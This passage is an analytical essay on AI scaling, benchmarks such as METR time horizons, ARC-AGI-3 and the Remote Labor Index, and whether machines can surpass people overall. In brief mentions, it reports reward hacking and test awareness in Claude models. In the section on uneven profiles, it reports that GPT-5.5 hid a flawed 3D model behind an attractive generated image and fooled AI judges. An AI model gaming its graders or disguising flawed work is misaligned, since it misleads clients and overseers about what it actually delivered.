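Finally, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to apply more reinforcement learning to smaller models. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because a mistake in the rewards can teach a model to chase scores. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that misbehaviour scores in automated tests of four recent Claude models fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan considers this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model also showed the most awareness that it was being tested. He would use loss as an early warning alongside capability scores and direct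 tests of whether models can evade monitoring.

Kaplan's first objection is a convincing argument against using perplexity to measure overall ability, but a weaker one against Pachocki's main idea, that better pretraining brings new abilities when the later training is equally good. Testing that idea would require models with different losses and the same later training. The closest public comparison is between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, whose later training took place in the same period. Fable 5.2 had the lower loss (0.237 against 0.243) and the higher capability score (179.4 against 177.4). This fits Pachocki's idea, but two models are far too few to establish it.

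### Whether scaling is running out

Even if more pretraining makes models more capable, companies might run out of text to train them on. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, and that developers would exhaust them between 2026 and 2032. In Hoffmann's formula, a model with unlimited parameters trained on 300 trillion tokens would have a loss of about 1.73, compared with Chinchilla's 1.94 and a floor of 1.69. So if the formula holds for more than 200 times as much data as Chinchilla had, developers could achieve most of the possible reduction in loss before running out of text. Companies also generate training data with their own models, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers needs few human examples.

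By the end of 2024, many observers thought that pretraining had stalled. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* noted that companies had been releasing smaller models with surprisingly good performance instead of larger and dramatically better ones. Anthropic, for example, had promised Claude 3.5 Opus that year but never released it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, saw growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall". According to OpenAI's figures, its loss had hardly moved. The steep fall in 2026 shows that the stall was temporary, and other kinds of training kept making models more capable while it lasted.

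Diminishing returns are built into the scaling law. In the example with Chinchilla, a hundredfold increase in computation halves the avoidable part of the loss, from 0.25 to 0.12, and halving it again takes about another hundredfold increase. But ability needn't rise in proportion to the fall in loss. For the ten-token answer, raising the accuracy of each token from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the success rate from 35 to 90 percent. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises a report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimated, with wide uncertainty, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and saw no strong diminishing returns. Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check that part.

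The benchmarks may also exaggerate what the models can do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that they favour tidy tasks which a computer can mark, and that AI does much worse on the messy work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent for writing code to run finished models. Naam is right that this is far from replacing a researcher, but the overall rate had doubled since March, when it was 23 percent.

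Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick* (2024) reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, held in April 2024 that human-level AI was still far off. One of his arguments against language models uses the same arithmetic as Schaeffer's objection. If each token has a 1 percent chance of taking the answer off course, a 1,000-token answer stays on course with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000, which would make long chains of reasoning hopeless. This assumes that a model can't recover from an error, but reasoning models often can. Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP takes about 73,000 lines of Lean, and a model that could never correct itself would have had practically no chance of completing it. Mathematical proofs don't test another of LeCun's arguments, that text contains too little information about the physical world.

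In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods which use growing computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, and enthusiasts for scaling often quote him. Yet in a 2025 interview he called language models a dead end, because they learn to imitate what people say and have no goal by which to tell whether they are right. He thought AI should learn from its own experience, and doubted that starting from human text would help in the long run. Reinforcement learning on proofs and programs gives models the kind of goal he said they lacked, and its success supports his emphasis on experience. But the strongest systems of 2026 began by imitating human text, so that starting point has worked much better than he expected. Sutton also objected that models don't keep learning from experience while people use them, and a proof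 produced by a model that has finished training doesn't address that objection.

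## From superiority at single tasks to superiority overall

Some people argue that because machines have overtaken humans at one task after another, there will eventually be no task at which humans are better. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, gave an early version of this argument in 1957. He said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that they would soon handle every kind of problem people work on. He also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

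In steps, the argument is:

1. Machines have overtaken people at many tasks, and the number is rising.
2. So for every task, there will eventually be a machine that does it better than people.
3. So there will eventually be a machine that does every task better than people.

Step 2 stretches a trend beyond the tasks it comes from, and step 3 doesn't follow from step 2.

### Moravec's flood

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave the argument its best-known image, a landscape of human competence that computers are slowly flooding. Arithmetic and rote memorisation lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computers had covered the lowlands half a century earlier, when they replaced human calculators and record clerks, and had reached the foothills by the time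 he wrote. Moravec expected them to cover the peaks within another half century.

The picture makes predictions only if a peak can be measured before the water reaches it. Moravec used computing power as the measure. He estimated that matching a human retina takes about 1,000 million instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain should take 100,000 times as much, and he expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030. This part of the forecast did well, as the best graphics cards for home computers have come close to that many calculations per second since 2022. But a computer with one of these cards still can't do everything a person can, so computing power is a poor measure of how high the peaks are.

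He also put theorem proving at about the height of chess. A program called EQP had recently proved a conjecture by Herbert Robbins that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. Yet computers did not prove the hardest theorems until 2026, several years after language models could keep up a conversation, which is surely part of social interaction. A single domain seems to cover a range of heights, with easy problems at the bottom and very hard ones at the top.

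The record of victories is still impressive:

| Year | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Draughts | Chinook takes the world title |
| 1997 | Chess | Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov in a match |
| 2015 | Classifying objects in photographs | A vision model does better than people are estimated to do |
| 2016–17 | Go | AlphaGo beats the world's best players |
| 2020 | Protein structure | AlphaFold predicts many structures about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them |
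| 2026 | Hurricane paths | A Google DeepMind model beats the official forecasts |
| 2026 | Very hard mathematics problems | GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6 percent on FrontierMath's Tier 4 |
| 2026 | Calculations in theoretical physics | GPT-6 Astra gets 49 out of 50 right |

The results for photographs and Go come from Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Michael Lowry compared hurricane forecasts up to early September 2026 and found that DeepMind's model was up to 30 percent better at five days. QbitAI reported the FrontierMath score. When Epoch AI launched that tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. The physics problems come from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026), which uses unpublished calculations that would typically take a world expert a day or less.

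These victories are of different kinds. AlphaFold was really competing with laboratory instruments and other programs, since nobody can work out a large protein's shape by thought alone. The physics problems had definite answers, and somebody had already decided that they were worth solving. A test can also measure much less than its name suggests. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives the example of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset and similar tests, which covered only a very limited kind of reading and often let programs find the right answer through statistical shortcuts. When machines outscored people on these tests, the results prompted headlines that computers were getting better than humans at reading.

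### Every task and one machine

Suppose that step 2 is true anyway. Write *B*(*m*, *t*) for "machine *m* is better than people at task *t*". In logical notation ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is", so the move to step 3 is

$$\forall t\,\exists m\; B(m,t)\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;\exists m\,\forall t\; B(m,t)$$

Even if for each task there is a machine that does it better than humans, it is a fallacy to conclude that one machine does every task better than humans. Every lock in a city has a key that opens it, but it doesn't follow that one key opens every lock.

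The obvious repair is to put all the machines in one box with a switchboard that sends each task to the right one. The box would then beat people at every task on the list. This works if somebody can identify each task and no task needs several machines to work closely together, but most jobs don't meet those conditions.

Take a job that needs twenty skills, such as designing houses. Suppose that a machine is twice as good as the best architect at nineteen of them, including drawing, costing and structural calculation, but can't find out what the client wants. Its average score is

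$$\frac{19 \times 2 + 1 \times 0}{20} = 1.9$$

or nearly twice the human level, and it still can't do the job. A list of victories reports a machine's best results. Overall superiority depends on its worst ones.

The machine could still transform the trade without being able to replace any architect completely. If the nineteen skills used to take up 95 percent of an architect's time, an architect who left them to the machine could design twenty times as many houses. If engineers then taught the machine to interview clients, that single improvement would take it from being unable to do the job to doing it better than anyone. Counting the skills at which the machine beat architects would have given little warning of this change, because the count would only have risen from nineteen to twenty.

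The list of tasks is also open. Nobody wrote software in 1900, and people keep inventing new games, sciences and professions. This looks like a permanent refuge for humans, but its size depends on how quickly machines catch up. If people create *n* new tasks a year, and machines take an average of *d* years to overtake them at each one, then the number of tasks at which people are still ahead settles at

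$$n \times d$$

If a hundred new tasks appeared each year and machines took two years to overtake people at each one, people would always be ahead at about 200 tasks. If machines took only a week, people would be ahead at about two. So a machine that learns new tasks quickly is much better evidence that machines could surpass people overall than a long list of tasks at which machines have already won.

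### The monkey in the tree

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the habit of treating early success as a step towards full intelligence the *first-step fallacy*. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom Mitchell quotes, described it as the belief that AI has been "inching along a continuum" since the first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

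Mitchell builds on this in the first of the four fallacies she identifies, the assumption that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. People hailed Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering program Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps towards general intelligence. Each did something impressive, and many people assumed that the whole field had advanced as much. Mitchell, like Dreyfus, sees common sense as the recurring obstacle.

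The critics are right that superiority at single tasks doesn't justify inferring superiority overall. But an early success can be progress towards a larger goal if the method that produced it keeps working further on. In 1926 Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which rose about 12 metres. A monkey could have climbed a tree to that height, but only the rocket was progress towards the moon, because larger rockets could use the same principle and trees can't grow that tall.

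Deep Blue's method didn't work outside chess. Moravec says its special chips gave it the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions per second when it played chess, but it had only a billion for anything else. Language models are more general. GPT-6 Astra achieved both the mathematics and the physics results in the table, and it also writes software and plays unfamiliar games. One system now has many of the victories at these tasks, so the gap that older critics saw between narrow and general systems is much smaller than it was. It hasn't closed, because the hurricane and protein programs are still specialized.

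Common sense has also turned out to be less of a barrier than Dreyfus or Mitchell expected. In tests published in 2025, GPT-4 already got full marks for everyday knowledge, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. The questions are simple, and a model that passes them may still make silly mistakes in an unusual situation. But Mitchell left open whether larger networks and more data could supply the understanding she thought was missing, and the results since then suggest that they at least help.

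### Humanity as the opponent

A newer criticism is that all these contests wrongly compare AI with individual people. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, an essay for The Conversation, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) call comparing the two "a category error". They argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. No scientist works alone, language took thousands of years of cooperation, and groups can outperform even their most capable member if they are diverse and communicate well. AI systems, they write, process information in isolation and don't cooperate.

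If it is one, it doesn't show that people are ahead any more than that machines are. Their stronger point is that beating individuals isn't the same as beating humanity, which is true and sets a much higher standard. But it concerns what machines achieve, and there is no reason to allow only people to work in groups. The claim that AI systems don't cooperate was out of date within months, when about 60 copies of Claude divided up the work on the Riemann hypothesis.

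Whether groups of machines will gain as much from cooperation as people did is a harder question. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* responds to an essay in *Science* by James Evans and colleagues. The blog post (2026) describes the argument that AI agents which socialise will become collectively intelligent because humanity did, and finds it hollow. One reason for doubt is that copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that *n* members of a group each estimate some quantity, and that ρ is the correlation between their errors. Averaging the estimates multiplies the variance of the error by

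$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}$$

Averaging the opinions of 60 members reduces the typical error (the square root of the variance) by 87 percent if their errors are independent, but by only 29 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, in which case adding thousands more members would hardly help. Diversity is therefore very valuable, as Rodriguez Louro and Rodger say. But averaging opinions is only one way to cooperate. Copies that divide up a proof and use a program to check every step don't need to make independent errors, because the program catches them.

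Rodriguez Louro and Rodger also point out that about 80 percent of online content is in just ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages. A model trained mostly on that content will have far less information about how speakers of the other languages live and think. This is a weakness if "virtually all cognitive domains" includes what those people know, and a benchmark in English won't measure it.

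### A score for breadth

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to measure breadth directly. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results, and adapted human tests of those abilities for machines. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means matching a well-educated adult.

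| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Storing memories, on which GPT-5 scored zero, is the twentieth skill in the example above. When a conversation ended, GPT-5 didn't keep what it had learned, so users had to explain everything again. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for the ways engineers work around this, such as writing very long prompts or letting the model search a database. They think these can hide a weakness without removing it, especially in work that builds up over weeks.

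A total score can also hide a missing ability. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a system with 90 percent for speed and nothing for storing memories would still get 9 points for speed, and asks whether anyone should call it generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects that averaging lets great strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give GPT-5 a total of zero, which seems too harsh for such a useful system. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten scores, which is better than either total.

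*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares several definitions of AGI and finds that the same evidence can satisfy one and not another. The models of 2025 fail the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues because it requires parity across the whole profile. The paper also notes that Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether a system must act on its own or only perform well when prompted.

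Few people would meet the standard of matching humans at everything. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing systems with a sample of people on ten mental faculties, and describes a hypothetical system that scores above the median on all of them. If the ten scores were independent, only one person in 1,024 would do that. The scores are correlated, so the real share is higher, but most people would still fail. Another hypothetical system reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. It would probably be more broadly able than any person alive, although tens of millions of people would beat it at any given faculty. It would be well above human level, but it wouldn't be superintelligence, which has to be far better than the best humans.

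Neither framework tests physical skills. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out movement and touch, so a system could score 100 and still be unable to make a bed. That is reasonable for a test of the mind, but it means the score doesn't cover locomotion or hand-eye coordination, two of Moravec's three peaks.

### Longer tasks and whole jobs

METR, the organisation that estimated the pace of progress at Anthropic, measures how long a task a model can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then give the same tasks to a model and fit a curve to its successes and failures. If *t* is the time a person needs, the curve has roughly the form

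$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where β controls how steeply success falls off. The *time horizon*, *h*, is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 40 hours and β equal to 1, a model would complete 80 percent of ten-hour tasks and 20 percent of 160-hour ones.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. The last figure could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models have reached about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The two reports are consistent, since a 12-hour horizon in February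 would reach about 46 hours at that rate by September, when Astra was available.

A long task isn't necessarily a broad one. A programmer can spend a week on a problem that needs only a few skills and has a clear test of success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of the new tasks, which depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR to use, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's own researchers do both as part of their ordinary work.

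Naam adds that the difference may be growing. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models could handle inside the company at an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly than expected from METR's chart. Real work has vague goals that change, and people may disagree about whether the result is any good. This makes real work harder for the models and harder to measure, so part of the difference could come from the measurements.

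METR has also compared agents and people by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment with a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since 2024, volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1 percent improvement took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. Six AI models then each had up to $10,000 to spend. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made the training about 1 and 1.5 percent faster. They achieved more for the money than a person up to a budget of at most $3,300, and less above it. Agents tended to find the cheap improvements quickly and then run out of ideas. These models came before GPT-6, so the budget above which people do better has probably changed.

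Whole paid jobs come closest to the example with twenty skills. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. In one project, a client supplies a scanned site plan and some photographs and wants a floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of the bathroom. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the paid professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best agent at first completed 2.5 percent of the projects, and that Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent less than eight months later.

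A rough calculation shows why the success rate can be so low for a model that is good at so many things. Suppose that each project requires twenty independent skills and fails if the model gets any one of them wrong. A model that gets each skill right 83 percent of the time would then complete about 2.5 percent of projects, and one that gets each right 91 percent of the time would complete about 16.1 percent. To complete nine projects in ten, it would have to get each skill right about 99.5 percent of the time. Real projects are less uniform, but the calculation suggests that a model could be close to mastering most of the skills long before it can complete most of the projects, and that its success rate could then rise very fast.

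### Games without instructions

None of these tests shows how a machine handles a task that nobody prepared it for. Handling such tasks is the most important ability because the list of tasks is open-ended. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this ability. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players get no instructions for an unfamiliar game and have to work out its rules and goal by trying things. People who had never seen the games solved all 135.

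The score depends on the number of moves. For each level it is

$$\left(\frac{\text{moves by the human}}{\text{moves by the machine}}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum of 1, where the human is the second best of ten first-time players. A machine that needs 12 moves where the person needed 10 gets 69 percent, and one that needs 100 gets 1 percent. Trying everything at random therefore earns almost nothing.

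In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1 percent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The scores since then are:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With saved reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
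| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The columns differ mostly in how much the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the other also preserves its earlier reasoning between moves. The standard scores for November come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The higher figure seems the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their train of thought after each move. Saving the reasoning also gives the model no information about the games, unlike an earlier experiment in which researchers built special software around Opus 4.6. The model then scored 97.1 percent on a game the software was made for and zero on one it wasn't.

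GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. ARC Prize observed that it did so by turning each game into a set of logical rules and inventing its own shorthand for tracking the position. This is strong evidence that the best models can learn at least one kind of new task about as quickly as people.

It is less clear how far this ability extends to other new tasks. ARC-AGI-3 was public by the time companies trained the later models, so they could have trained them on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a test on a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 worked out the rules of one game before making a move, because the game used common mechanics. When another game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. The ability also depends heavily on the model.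 On ARC Prize's list of results, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 89 percent on the first version of ARC-AGI and under 3 percent on the third.

*DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that imitate the logic of ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of coloured grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3 itself, completed every level. The games weren't exact copies, since some of the original puzzles depend on spatial relationships, but the result suggests that Gemini could often work out hidden rules and that its trouble with ARC-AGI-3 was mainly in seeing the board.

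### Why the profile stays uneven

Differences in feedback explain much of the pattern. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answers, and the freelance projects have no such check. When the researchers replaced the human judges with AI ones, the AI judges rated GPT-5.5 almost three times too highly. GPT-5.5 had covered up a flawed 3D model of a building with an attractive picture from an image generator. Detecting the flaws required opening the 3D model in the right software, which AI agents are bad at. Training agents on such a judge's ratings would partly teach them to fool the judge.

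Evolution also partly explains why machines surpass people at some tasks sooner than others. In an essay on Moravec's paradox, Epoch AI argues that the brain must have better algorithms than today's AI systems, which need far more data to learn. But only some of the brain's algorithms are that good, mainly the old ones for seeing and moving. Those for reading are not, and a language model can go through 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer questions about them, which no human can do. On this account, machines should surpass people soonest at tasks the brain did not evolve to do. The available training data favors the same order, since people have written down a great deal of mathematics and almost nothing about how to tie a shoelace by feel.

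Whether the unevenness is shrinking depends on how one measures it. GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten abilities, and GPT-5 on only one. Yet the standard deviation of the ten scores rose slightly, from 2.7 to 3.1 points, because the strong abilities improved more than the weak ones. The average score more than doubled, so the standard deviation fell by almost half relative to it. The 2026 results are also mixed. Performance on unfamiliar games rose from one of the worst weaknesses to roughly human level in about six months, but METR's staff still found nothing they could use among the tests that models designed.

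A machine can surpass people overall without being equally good at everything. Its weakest important ability only has to pass the human level, and that can happen even while the gap between its strongest and weakest abilities keeps growing.

### When a task stops counting

The record of victories looks less impressive because people keep revising what counts as intelligent, a tendency called the *AI effect*. Scientific American credits the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter with observing that whenever a machine crosses the borders of "real intelligence", people redraw them and demote the task to something merely mechanical. People treated chess as a sign of thinking until 1997, after which it suddenly counted for less. Hardly anyone now considers a spreadsheet intelligent, but Moravec recalled that the public saw the first computers as "giant brains" because arithmetic on that scale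 had always taken intelligence, training and concentration.

People stopped treating chess as a sign of intelligence after a machine mastered it, partly out of pride and partly because they had learned something. Until then, everyone who played chess well could also do many other things. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play superbly and do nothing else, so good chess stopped being evidence of general ability. Changing one's mind about chess was therefore sensible. It is less sensible to dismiss a system that also proves theorems, writes software and learns new games, because the objection to Deep Blue was that it could do only one thing.

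Test makers introduce a corresponding bias. They retire a test once machines do well on it and replace it with one on which machines do badly, so the newest test nearly always shows machines failing. In March 2026 *ARC-AGI-3* was, as far as its makers knew, the only general test of AI agents that models had not yet mastered. It kept that status for about half a year. Whether machines appear far behind humans or already ahead therefore depends on whether one looks only at the newest test or only at the retired ones.

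ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, changes them deliberately. It aims to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, so for each new version it looks for tasks that people still learn more efficiently. If honest attempts to find such tasks kept failing, that would be better evidence of human-level AI than any single score. Faisal reports that the foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, about inventing new ideas. Most people rarely invent anything, so the designers will have to choose carefully whom to compare the machines with. A test that only a few exceptional people can pass could show that machines fall short of the best humans, but not that they lack an ability everybody has.
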